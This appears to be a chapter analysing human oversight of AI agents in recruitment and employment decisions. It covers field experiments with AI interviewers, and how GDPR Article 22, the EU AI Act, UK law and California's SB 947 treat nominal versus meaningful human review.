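
A recruiter and an agent can judge different things. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But two sets of field experiments in recruitment also suggest that dividing the work helps. In both, AI interviewed the applicants and people decided what to do with the results.

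The larger one is Jabarian and Henkel's experiment at PSG Global Solutions, which covered 48 vacancies in the Philippines. According to Zhao and Wei, the direct comparison between human and AI interviewers included 53,660 applicants. Recruiters offered jobs to 8.70% of applicants who had a human interviewer and 9.73% of those who had the AI, the 12% increase mentioned earlier. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay at least a month.

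The recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. One reason it didn't may be consistency. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters but covered more of the topics on average and drew out more of the kind of answers that usually led to offers.

The recruiters may also have been more generous to people they hadn't interviewed themselves. They gave the AI's interviewees higher scores, mostly by moving low scores up to medium. If generosity were the whole explanation, the extra hires should have been worse. But retention rose by more than offers did, and the 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's study reports no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

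AI interviews save recruiters less time than they seem to. Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one they had led, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, presumably because they hadn't been there. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid post as the firm's chief AI economist, so independent replication would be valuable.

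The second set, reported in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Better Together*), tested what recruiters gain from an AI interview report. It began with 4,323 applicants for four junior technical jobs. The 1,108 who completed an AI interview were randomly assigned to recruiters with or without the report. In blind final interviews, hiring managers passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

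In the other experiment, the researchers randomly divided 34,493 applicants for a junior web-developer job between ordinary CV screening and a process that began with an AI interview. Recruiters then chose 35 finalists from each group. The pass rate was 54% with the AI interview and 34% without it.

Both gaps are large but uncertain, since the two experiments had only 140 and 70 finalists. The first gap is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points. The second is 20 points with a standard error of 11.8, so it could be zero. Two of the four researchers work at micro1, which makes the interview software. Nobody followed the successful candidates to see how well they did the job.

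The improvement probably came about because the report gave recruiters information that wasn't in the CV. About 21% of the people who completed the AI interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill on their CV but showed no sign of it when questioned. An outside expert who read 60 of the transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's skill ratings.

To provide this information, applicants had to complete an interview that took 30 to 40 minutes. Only a quarter of those invited did so, and in practice recruiters ignored the rest. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours for every hour recruiters saved.

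These experiments show that people can choose better when AI gives them better evidence. They can't show how much the people added, because none included a group in which the AI chose alone. A recruiter might have made better decisions than the AI would have made from its own interviews, or worse ones, as the doctors did with the MRI scans.

### What a person may know that the agent doesn't

Even when an agent is more accurate on average, a person may know something that settles a particular case. Researchers call this a "broken leg" case, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In his example, a formula correctly predicts a man's weekly trips to the cinema until he breaks his leg, and anyone who knows about the injury should then ignore the formula.

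The director who knew that Ibrahim Diallo still had a job was in this position, and so is the manager who knows that one of two nurses would be just as happy with leave in September. But a recruiter who reads the same CV as the agent usually has no such knowledge. Any advantage the recruiter has comes from understanding the CV better, for example by knowing that work in a hospital store involves logistics.

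Extra information doesn't always help. The managers in the hiring-test study had met the applicants and still chose worse on average, perhaps because it's easy to mistake a good impression for a decisive fact that the test missed. It would be reasonable to ask reviewers who override the agent which fact it lacked, and to be more suspicious of an override based on a general feeling about the person being assessed.

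Some decisions also have no right answer to compare the agent's with. If an employee asks for bereavement leave after a friend dies, and the policy mentions only relatives, someone must decide how much the friendship counts. More data on past requests would show what managers usually did, but not whether the employer should keep doing it.

### Being heard, and by whom

People also care about how an employer reaches a decision. An applicant who is allowed to explain a gap in her CV has had a fairer hearing than one who isn't, even if the employer rejects both. Some laws also give people a right to be heard. It is less clear that the listener has to be human.

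When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose, 78% picked the AI interviewer. Applicants in the AI group found the conversation less natural, but they were about as willing to recommend the firm as those who had spoken to a recruiter. They were also less likely to report gender discrimination (3.3% versus 6.0%). However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7% of the interviews.

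Jabarian and Henkel told every applicant that a person would review the interview and make the decision, so the 78% preferred AI as the interviewer, not as the decision-maker. In earlier studies, applicants reacted better to an employer when a human manager had reviewed the AI's rejection, which suggests that many people do distinguish between these roles.

Applicants dislike interviews with no interviewer. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, some applicants had to record answers to set questions without a human or AI interviewer. The share who continued with their application was about 53% lower than among applicants who faced no interview, compared with about 20% lower for a live online interview with a person. Many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out when asked to record answers, and women were less likely than men to complete the recordings.

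A separate survey experiment with more than 600 people linked the reluctance to beliefs that recorded interviews were less fair and that more people would be competing. The live group had only 94 applicants, so the 20% figure is rough. The contrast with the Philippine study suggests that applicants may care more about whether an interviewer responds than whether it is human, although the countries and jobs were also very different.

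Letting people choose between a human and an AI can also harm some of them. In the Philippines, applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports that the choice helps firms and highly skilled applicants, but leaves less experienced applicants worse off than if the firm had assigned the interviewer. An employer that offers a human alternative should therefore check who uses it and what happens to them.

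Employees have different concerns from applicants, because they already have a relationship with the people who decide about them. IBM's experience after it closed its HR phone line suggests that employees will accept software for routine matters if they can still reach someone. An employee who has to explain a miscarriage or a mental illness to get leave may feel very differently about telling an agent. Some would find it easier than telling a person and others would find it insulting, which is a good reason to let the employee choose.

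### Someone who answers for the result

Adding a named person to the decision gives the applicant or employee someone to ask for reasons, and the employer someone who must have them. Both benefits hold even if that person is no more accurate than the agent. A manager who must tell an employee face to face why she is losing her job has a motive, which an agent lacks, to check the facts. People who help choose a new colleague may also feel more responsible for making the appointment work, a possibility that Aka and colleagues raised but did not test.

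Naming a person is of little use if that person can't change the result. The warehouse recruiter could honestly tell the storekeeper only that the agent found no logistics experience.

Accountability doesn't always require a person to approve each case. A head of recruitment could answer for the choice of agent, its criteria and the number of good applicants the agent rejects, and would have far more power over all three than a recruiter with 24 seconds for each application. That isn't enough for a dismissal, because the employee needs to be told why she lost her job, and a manager who knows only that the agent is usually right can't tell her.

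## What do European and British rules require of the reviewer?

European and British regulators treat a nominal sign-off as no review. An employer whose recruiter only clicks "approve" therefore owes the applicant the same protections as one that lets an agent decide alone. It is less clear how much checking is enough. The most detailed European rules won't apply to employers until December 2027.

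### What "solely" means in Article 22

The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example, so the rule can cover the rejection of a job applicant. It can also cover dismissal, which has legal effects. Refusing leave for an operation probably counts too, but refusing a day's holiday may be too minor.

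Article 22 applies to any software, whether or not it uses AI. If Ibrahim Diallo had worked in Europe, he could have invoked it against the ordinary automation that cut off his access and his pay.

An employer may still automate a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Employers can seldom rely safely on consent, because regulators doubt that applicants and employees are free to refuse. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

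The EU's national data protection authorities wrote in joint guidelines in 2018 that an employer can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by putting a person somewhere in the process. Human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", they wrote, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's results without any actual influence on them, the decision is still solely automated.

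This test overlaps with the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Authority is a form of causal power, and competence and access to the data provide epistemic access. The guidelines set no minimum time per case, but a recruiter with 24 seconds per application can hardly consider all the relevant data.

The guidelines also suggest that a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may need to sift out irrelevant ones automatically. That employer can automate the first sift openly and offer the safeguards, instead of asking a recruiter to approve thousands of rejections. The warehouse company, with four hundred applications, would find it harder to argue that automation was necessary.

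### The drivers who lost their Uber accounts

A Dutch case shows how a court applies the test. Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its international headquarters, after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software had detected suspicious patterns in how they used the app. The drivers denied any fraud and argued that an algorithm had dismissed them.

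Uber replied that the software only raised signals, which a specialist risk team then investigated, and that drivers lost their accounts only if two team members agreed. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in March 2021. On paper, Uber's arrangement was much stronger than the warehouse company's, because two specialists examined each case instead of one recruiter working through a queue.

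The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber hadn't explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and it hadn't heard the drivers' side before deciding. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. Because losing an account also affected the drivers significantly, Uber had to tell them about the logic behind the decisions. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court did not accept that as a reason to withhold an explanation.

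In October 2023, the district court found that Uber still hadn't told two drivers enough to comply, and by then the daily penalties had reached €584,000.

Uber lost in the Court of Appeal because it couldn't prove that the risk team's work had made a difference, though the court did not find that the team had ignored the cases. A log of approvals would not be enough for an employer in the same position, which would have to show who the reviewers were, what they knew and looked at, and that they could reach a different result and sometimes did. The warehouse company has less evidence than Uber had, only a recruiter's name and a click.

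### A credit score that was already a decision

The EU Court of Justice also extended Article 22 in December 2023. The case began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. The applicant then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

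The Court reasoned that "decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and according to the Wiesbaden court, a score that was too low led to a refusal in almost every case. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly even though a lender issued the refusal.

The Court also noted that SCHUFA's reading would have left the applicant without an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The Court therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

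SCHUFA was about credit, so applying it to hiring is an inference. In the earlier example, a recruiter reads only the 60 applications that an agent shortlists from 1,000. The agent's ranking determined the outcome for the other 940, so under the Court's reasoning, leaving them off the shortlist looks like an automated decision to reject them. The argument is much weaker for Jobindex, where recruiters often search beyond the software's list.

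If nobody at the employer looked at the 940 applicants, their rejection is solely automated under the ordinary test, even without the SCHUFA ruling. The employer therefore gains little by replying that SCHUFA was an outside company, while the employer runs the agent itself and answers for the rejection. The ruling matters more when a recruiter does look at the applicants but nearly always follows the agent, or when an outside firm scores applicants under its own rules and sends the employer only the results.

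The ruling is harder to apply to a recruiter who opens every file, thinks about it and agrees with the agent 99% of the time, because a low override rate doesn't prove that the recruiter relies heavily on the agent.

If Article 22 does cover the shortlist, the employer may use it only if one of the three exceptions applies, and must provide the safeguards. The employer must also explain the decision on request. In a 2025 case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that the explanation must be understandable and cover the procedure and principles actually used on the person's data. The hospital storekeeper could use this right to find out that the agent hadn't counted her six years in a hospital store as logistics.

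### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR focuses on whether a person took part in a particular decision, while the EU AI Act focuses more on whether people can supervise the system. For AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 sets out how the supplier must design the system for oversight, and Article 26 sets out the duties of the organisation using it, here the employer.

The table lists the abilities that the supplier must make possible under Article 14, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

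| The reviewer must be able to | In the warehouse example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly | Know that the agent tends to misjudge unusual careers |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Treat "no logistics experience" as a claim to check |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether the agent found evidence against the storekeeper or only failed to find evidence for her |
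| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Put her application back into consideration |
| Interrupt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar | Halt the rejection emails while a colleague checks the criteria |

Being aware of automation bias may not achieve much, given how little effect a warning had on the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment.

Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, follow the supplier's instructions and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Before using the system at work, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives that it will do so. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

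Article 26 also partly fills a gap in Article 14, which does not mention input. An employer that controls the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty is still narrower than input review, because the CVs could meet the standard even if the instructions defined logistics too narrowly.

Neither article requires a person to approve each case. Article 14 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a human on the loop could be enough for some uses. Neither article states how many cases one reviewer may handle. An employer could therefore satisfy much of the AI Act with a well-designed stop button and trained staff, but still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR because the staff rarely look at individual cases.

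### The delay to December 2027

Employers were due to start following these rules on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties for stand-alone systems used in recruitment, personnel management and performance evaluation now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies in the meantime.

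According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market before the new date has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An employer could therefore keep using an agent from 2027 without the new oversight duties, but vendors update agents often, so many may not stay exempt for long.

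The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A supplier that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Suppliers therefore still have no official standard that describes adequate human oversight.

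The Omnibus also softened a duty that had already taken effect. Employers and suppliers originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Cuatrecasas reports that they now have to "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy, and needn't guarantee that any particular person reaches a given level. Article 26 will partly restore the duty for reviewers of high-risk systems by separately requiring competence and training. Until then, an employer could offer a short online course and still assign a reviewer who learned little from it.

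### Which HR tasks are high-risk?

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk. In employment, these include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring or evaluating workers' performance and behaviour, and making decisions that affect promotion, termination or the terms of a working relationship.

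Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance, health or reliability.

The Commission explains how to apply these rules in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It published the draft on 19 May 2026 and asked for comments by 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026). This appears to be the latest version. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, describes the draft as non-binding and expects the final text by the end of the year in its blog post *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026).

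An employer can't avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk category by adding a reviewer. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines* explains that the classification depends on the system's purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) says a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a person makes the final one. Under the GDPR, by contrast, meaningful review takes a decision outside Article 22.

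The answers in the next table are inferences from the wording of Annex III and Article 6(3).

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Filters or ranks applications | Yes | Annex III names this use, and ranking people normally involves profiling |
| Books interviews with people a recruiter has chosen | Probably not | It is a narrow procedural task |
| Approves annual leave from the balance and the rota | Probably not | It applies set rules and doesn't evaluate the employee |
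| Decides on disputed sick leave or competing requests | Possibly | It may affect the terms of work, and may evaluate someone's health or reliability |
| Recommends whom to dismiss | Yes | Annex III covers decisions on termination |
| Closes accounts and works out final pay after a person has decided | Probably not | It carries out a decision that someone else has made |

The difficult cases are agents that combine these tasks. An agent that ranks applicants and also books their interviews is still ranking applicants, so the supplier can't claim the exemption because of the scheduling. An offboarding agent that treats an expired contract date as proof that someone has left comes close to deciding the termination itself, as the old system did with Diallo. The Commission's draft also covers such combinations. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*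 (2026) lists "complex or agentic systems" among the topics the draft clarifies.

Some software that handles employee leave may fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI doesn't cover programs that only follow rules written by people. An employer that uses conventional software to calculate annual leave, and a language model only to understand requests, would have a simpler system and perhaps fewer legal duties. An employee wrongly refused leave could still invoke Article 22 of the GDPR if the refusal was serious enough.

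### Platform workers and the right to a human decision

The clearest European rule against automated dismissal is in the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that does the worker equivalent harm.

Workers can also ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and a platform must give them written reasons when it suspends or closes their account. If they ask for a review, the platform has two weeks to give them a precise written answer. It must correct a decision that infringed their rights or, if that isn't possible, pay compensation.

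The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override an automated decision. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish these people for overriding a decision. The AI Act doesn't give reviewers in other workplaces any comparable protection.

Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) describes the directive as a ban on "firing by algorithm", which is accurate if a person really makes the decision. A platform could still have software recommend a deactivation and an employee approve it in seconds, and a court would then have to decide whether a person had made the decision. The Amsterdam ruling suggests how a court might approach this, although it applied a different law.

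Most workers can't use these rights yet. A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass those laws, and all but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery, drivers* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and reports that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch.

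The Commission can take governments that are late to implement a directive to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for implementing an earlier directive on whistleblowers late. In the meantime, a driver in Germany whose account an app closes has to rely on existing national law and the GDPR, as the drivers in Amsterdam did.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

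Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law doesn't fully define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

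The ICO set out its interpretation on 31 March 2026 in draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The guidance was still a draft in May, when the ICO published an accompanying impact assessment. Its test is similar in substance to the European one. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. Someone who can only reverse a rejection after the applicant complains wouldn't meet the test.

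The ICO also reads "decision" broadly, as any "conclusion or outcome" that meets certain conditions, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*. Leaving someone off a shortlist could therefore count as a decision, even if a manager later chooses whom to hire. Applying SCHUFA to a shortlist leads to much the same result.

Britain differs from the EU mainly in what happens when an employer fails the test. In the EU the employer needs one of the three exceptions, while in Britain it can usually go ahead if it tells the person about the decision and lets them respond, ask for human intervention and contest it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

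A British warehouse company could therefore let its agent reject the storekeeper without a person reviewing her application first, provided it told her so and offered her the safeguards. This has an advantage over a nominal sign-off, because the company would have to admit that software made the decision. Anyone who reviewed her case afterwards would also have her own explanation of what running a hospital store involves, which the recruiter never saw. But this protects only applicants who complain. Someone who receives a standard rejection email may not realise she can challenge the decision, or may apply elsewhere instead.

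Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* describes "more onerous" rules for decisions that use special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity, religion or trade union membership, and a "more relaxed position" for decisions that use other data. An employer generally needs the person's explicit consent or a legal basis in the substantial public interest to let an agent decide alone using special category data. A British employer that lets an agent refuse sick leave based on a doctor's note would therefore take a much greater legal risk than one that lets it refuse a holiday request.

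Organisations don't yet put meaningful human involvement into practice consistently, according to evidence that the ICO mentions in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026).

### Is the EU changing Article 22 as well?

The EU is also considering changes to Article 22 but has not adopted any. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a package of amendments separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal would have presented solely automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions, instead of starting from a person's right not to be subject to them. It would also have clarified that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

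By March 2026, the first draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. That reading comes from *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the changes. The Council's later draft from May, *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text* (2026), still refers to a right not to be subject to these decisions. But its explanatory text seems to keep the Commission's point that an employer could automate a decision even if a person could take it.

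The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists a change to Article 22. The Brussels Times reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, so the final wording could still change.

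The point about necessity would matter greatly in recruitment. At present, the warehouse company would struggle to argue that it must reject four hundred applicants automatically, because a recruiter could read their applications in about 30 hours at four and a half minutes each. If the company no longer had to show that a person couldn't do the work, it could more easily let the agent decide and offer human intervention to applicants who asked for it. European law would then be closer to Britain's, and more of the reviewer's work would begin with a complaint.

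## What do American rules require of the reviewer?

The United States has no general counterpart to the European rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A reviewer's duties depend on the state or city and the type of decision. The strictest rule is probably California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer that dismisses or disciplines someone mainly because of an automated system's output must first have a person find evidence to support it. The law doesn't protect job applicants.

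### The duty to corroborate

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system for a disciplinary or termination decision. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The definition covers software that uses AI or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation, so it would include an AI agent that recommends dismissals.

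The reviewer can corroborate the decision with the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer could still dismiss the person if it had enough other evidence.

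California's SB 947 gives the reviewer unusual power because the employer must drop the output if nobody can find support for it. European rules, by comparison, require a reviewer who is able to disagree. But SB 947 sets no minimum for the reviewer's time, training or competence. It forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights or help to enforce the law, but it doesn't mention reviewers who refuse to corroborate a decision.

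An employer that relied primarily on the system must also give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name someone to contact and explain that retaliation is illegal. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used.

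The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper check takes an HR officer an hour and costs $50. An employer that cares only about this penalty would save money by skipping the check unless its chance of being caught was above 10%:

$50 ÷ $500 = 10%

The risk is larger because public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Employees can't sue under the law directly, but National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts that some will try to do so through another California statute, which lets employees enforce the state's labour code on behalf of themselves and their colleagues.

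### One dismissal under the law

Suppose an agent at a warehouse in California monitors attendance, and the company's policy allows dismissal after six unexcused absences in three months. The agent flags a picker with nine absences and recommends dismissing her. She spent four of those days caring for her father after a fall. Her manager had approved the leave, but the approval never reached the attendance system. She has only five unexcused absences, which is below the limit.

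An HR manager might read the recommendation and click "approve" ten seconds later. The company could argue that it didn't rely solely on the agent, because a person took part. SB 947 doesn't define "solely", so a court might or might not accept that argument. Even if it did, the company would still have broken the law, because it relied primarily on the agent and nobody corroborated the agent's output. If the company's notice to the picker said that someone had corroborated it, the notice would also be false.

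The employment law firm Fisher Phillips similarly warned in *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* that clicking "approve" probably wouldn't be enough. The firm was discussing the bill as introduced in February 2026, and the wording changed several times afterwards.

The HR manager might instead open the attendance log and count nine absences. This is a weak check because the agent used the same log, and the mistake is in the log. But it may satisfy SB 947, which lets a reviewer corroborate a decision with the data that produced it. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that the reviewer will need to look at evaluations, personnel files and other evidence. That is good advice, but SB 947 lists these only as things that supporting information "may include".

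A reviewer who checked the picker's leave file, or asked her about the absences, would find the four approved days. The agent's output would then be inaccurate, and the company couldn't use it to dismiss her. If the file instead confirmed nine unexcused absences, the company could send the notice.

The company could also claim that the agent was not the "primary" basis for the decision. For example, the picker's supervisor might have given her two written warnings about poor work and recommended dismissal before the agent flagged her. If the company relied mainly on those, it wouldn't have to corroborate the agent's output or send the notice. SB 947 doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review predicts that employers and employees will fight over its meaning in court.

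In such a dispute, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. Warnings written before the agent made its recommendation would help the employer prove this, while a list of reasons written afterwards would be much less convincing.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. The burden moves to the employer once someone shows that it used a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", a phrase that leaves out termination. The omission is probably a drafting slip, since the same clause mentions termination later. National Law Review reads the phrase as covering termination too, but an employer might argue otherwise. The larger problem is that an employer doesn't send a notice if it says the agent wasn't the primary basis for the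 decision. The picker may then never learn that the employer used an agent, and nobody will ask the employer to prove anything.

### How the bill became narrower

California's legislature had passed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it that October. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on employers using even harmless tools, and to a ban on using customer ratings as the main input for employment decisions. HR Dive reports that he also expected the state's forthcoming privacy rules to address some of the same problems.

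The table compares the final version of SB 7, from LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), with the law Newsom signed a year later.

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | To affected workers, and to job applicants | None |
| Review when the employer relies primarily on the system | Review the output, and gather and review any other relevant information | Corroborate with the data behind the output or other information |
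| If the output can't be corroborated | No rule | The employer may not use it |
| Employee's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months' data | A description of the data |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once someone shows it used a system |

SB 947 is therefore stronger than SB 7 in two ways, but its reviewer may not have to look beyond the system's own data. The version before the Assembly committee in June 2026 still required an "independent investigation", but the bill later lost that requirement. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, also changed its description. In May, its *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) promised "independent verification", but by August its *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) promised only "verification".

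Earlier drafts also let workers sue for damages themselves and covered the "deactivation" of people who work through apps. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers removed both provisions.

The law's main sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), presents it as a way to keep people in control when a decision affects someone's livelihood. In a letter to the Assembly committee, the federation and its allies argued that employers had always tried to raise productivity, but that automated systems let them do so with new speed, scale and secrecy. They pointed to Amazon warehouses, where they said workers had skipped bathroom breaks to meet quotas set by algorithms. They stressed that employers could keep using these systems if a person independently corroborated decisions to dismiss or discipline.

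The business coalition, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, replied that the bill would burden employers of every size and expose even the smallest to costly lawsuits over any mistake. It accepted that dismissing people "solely based on automated tools" was a concern, but said the bill went well beyond that. It also warned that the bill would make it harder to develop tools that can help reduce bias in decisions. State senator Steven Choi had similarly objected in his *Veto Request* (2025) that SB 7 regulated decisions in which people were already involved, and that unions could waive it in their contracts. SB 947 also allows a waiver if the union contract protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

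The business groups are right that SB 947 covers more than fully automated dismissals, but a law that banned only relying solely on an automated system would have been easy to avoid. An employer could add a nominal sign-off and argue that a person had made the decision. The objection about cost is weaker now that lawmakers have dropped the independent investigation and workers' own right to sue. An hour spent checking the file is a small expense for one dismissal. The duty would be much more expensive for an employer that disciplines thousands of people a year for lateness, but its reviewers would also be the most likely to approve whatever the system recommended.

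### Who and what the law leaves out

SB 947 does not help job applicants rejected by an agent, because it covers only employees, and only discipline and termination. The hospital storekeeper could not use it to demand that a person read her application. SB 7 would have given her only a notice that the employer used an automated system, not a reviewer. SB 947's review duty also excludes promotions, pay and refusals of leave, so an agent could refuse a California employee's leave without anyone corroborating the decision, although other laws might make the refusal illegal.

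SB 947 also wouldn't help contractors such as the Amazon Flex driver Stephen Normandin. It probably wouldn't have helped Ibrahim Diallo, who lost access to his workplace in Los Angeles, even if he had counted as an employee. The old system that locked him out followed a chain of fixed instructions, so it may not have met the law's definition. The law also excludes "identity and access management tools", which control logins and key cards. And nobody had decided to dismiss Diallo, so there was no decision for a reviewer to corroborate.

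California's civil rights rules cover automated hiring. According to CDF Labor Law, the rules have been in force since October 2025 and require employers using automated systems not to discriminate. A careless reading of the storekeeper's CV isn't discrimination in itself, so the rules would help her only if the agent's mistake was connected to a protected characteristic such as sex or age.

### How the privacy rules define human involvement

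The privacy rules Newsom was waiting for apply to hiring. The California Privacy Protection Agency completed them in September 2025, and companies already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act, mainly companies that have more than about $26 million in annual revenue or whose business depends on large amounts of personal data. The Act protects job applicants, employees and contractors as well as customers.

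The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or "substantially replaces" it, in significant decisions such as hiring, promotion, pay and termination. Technology substantially replaces a person when a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. For that involvement to count, the reviewer must

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
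- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

These requirements resemble the European regulators' test. The warehouse recruiter who read one line and clicked "approve" had analysed nothing, so the agent's rejection of the storekeeper would count as made without human involvement. A recruiter who read her application, knew what the agent's note meant and could reinstate her would meet the requirements, even if they still rejected her.

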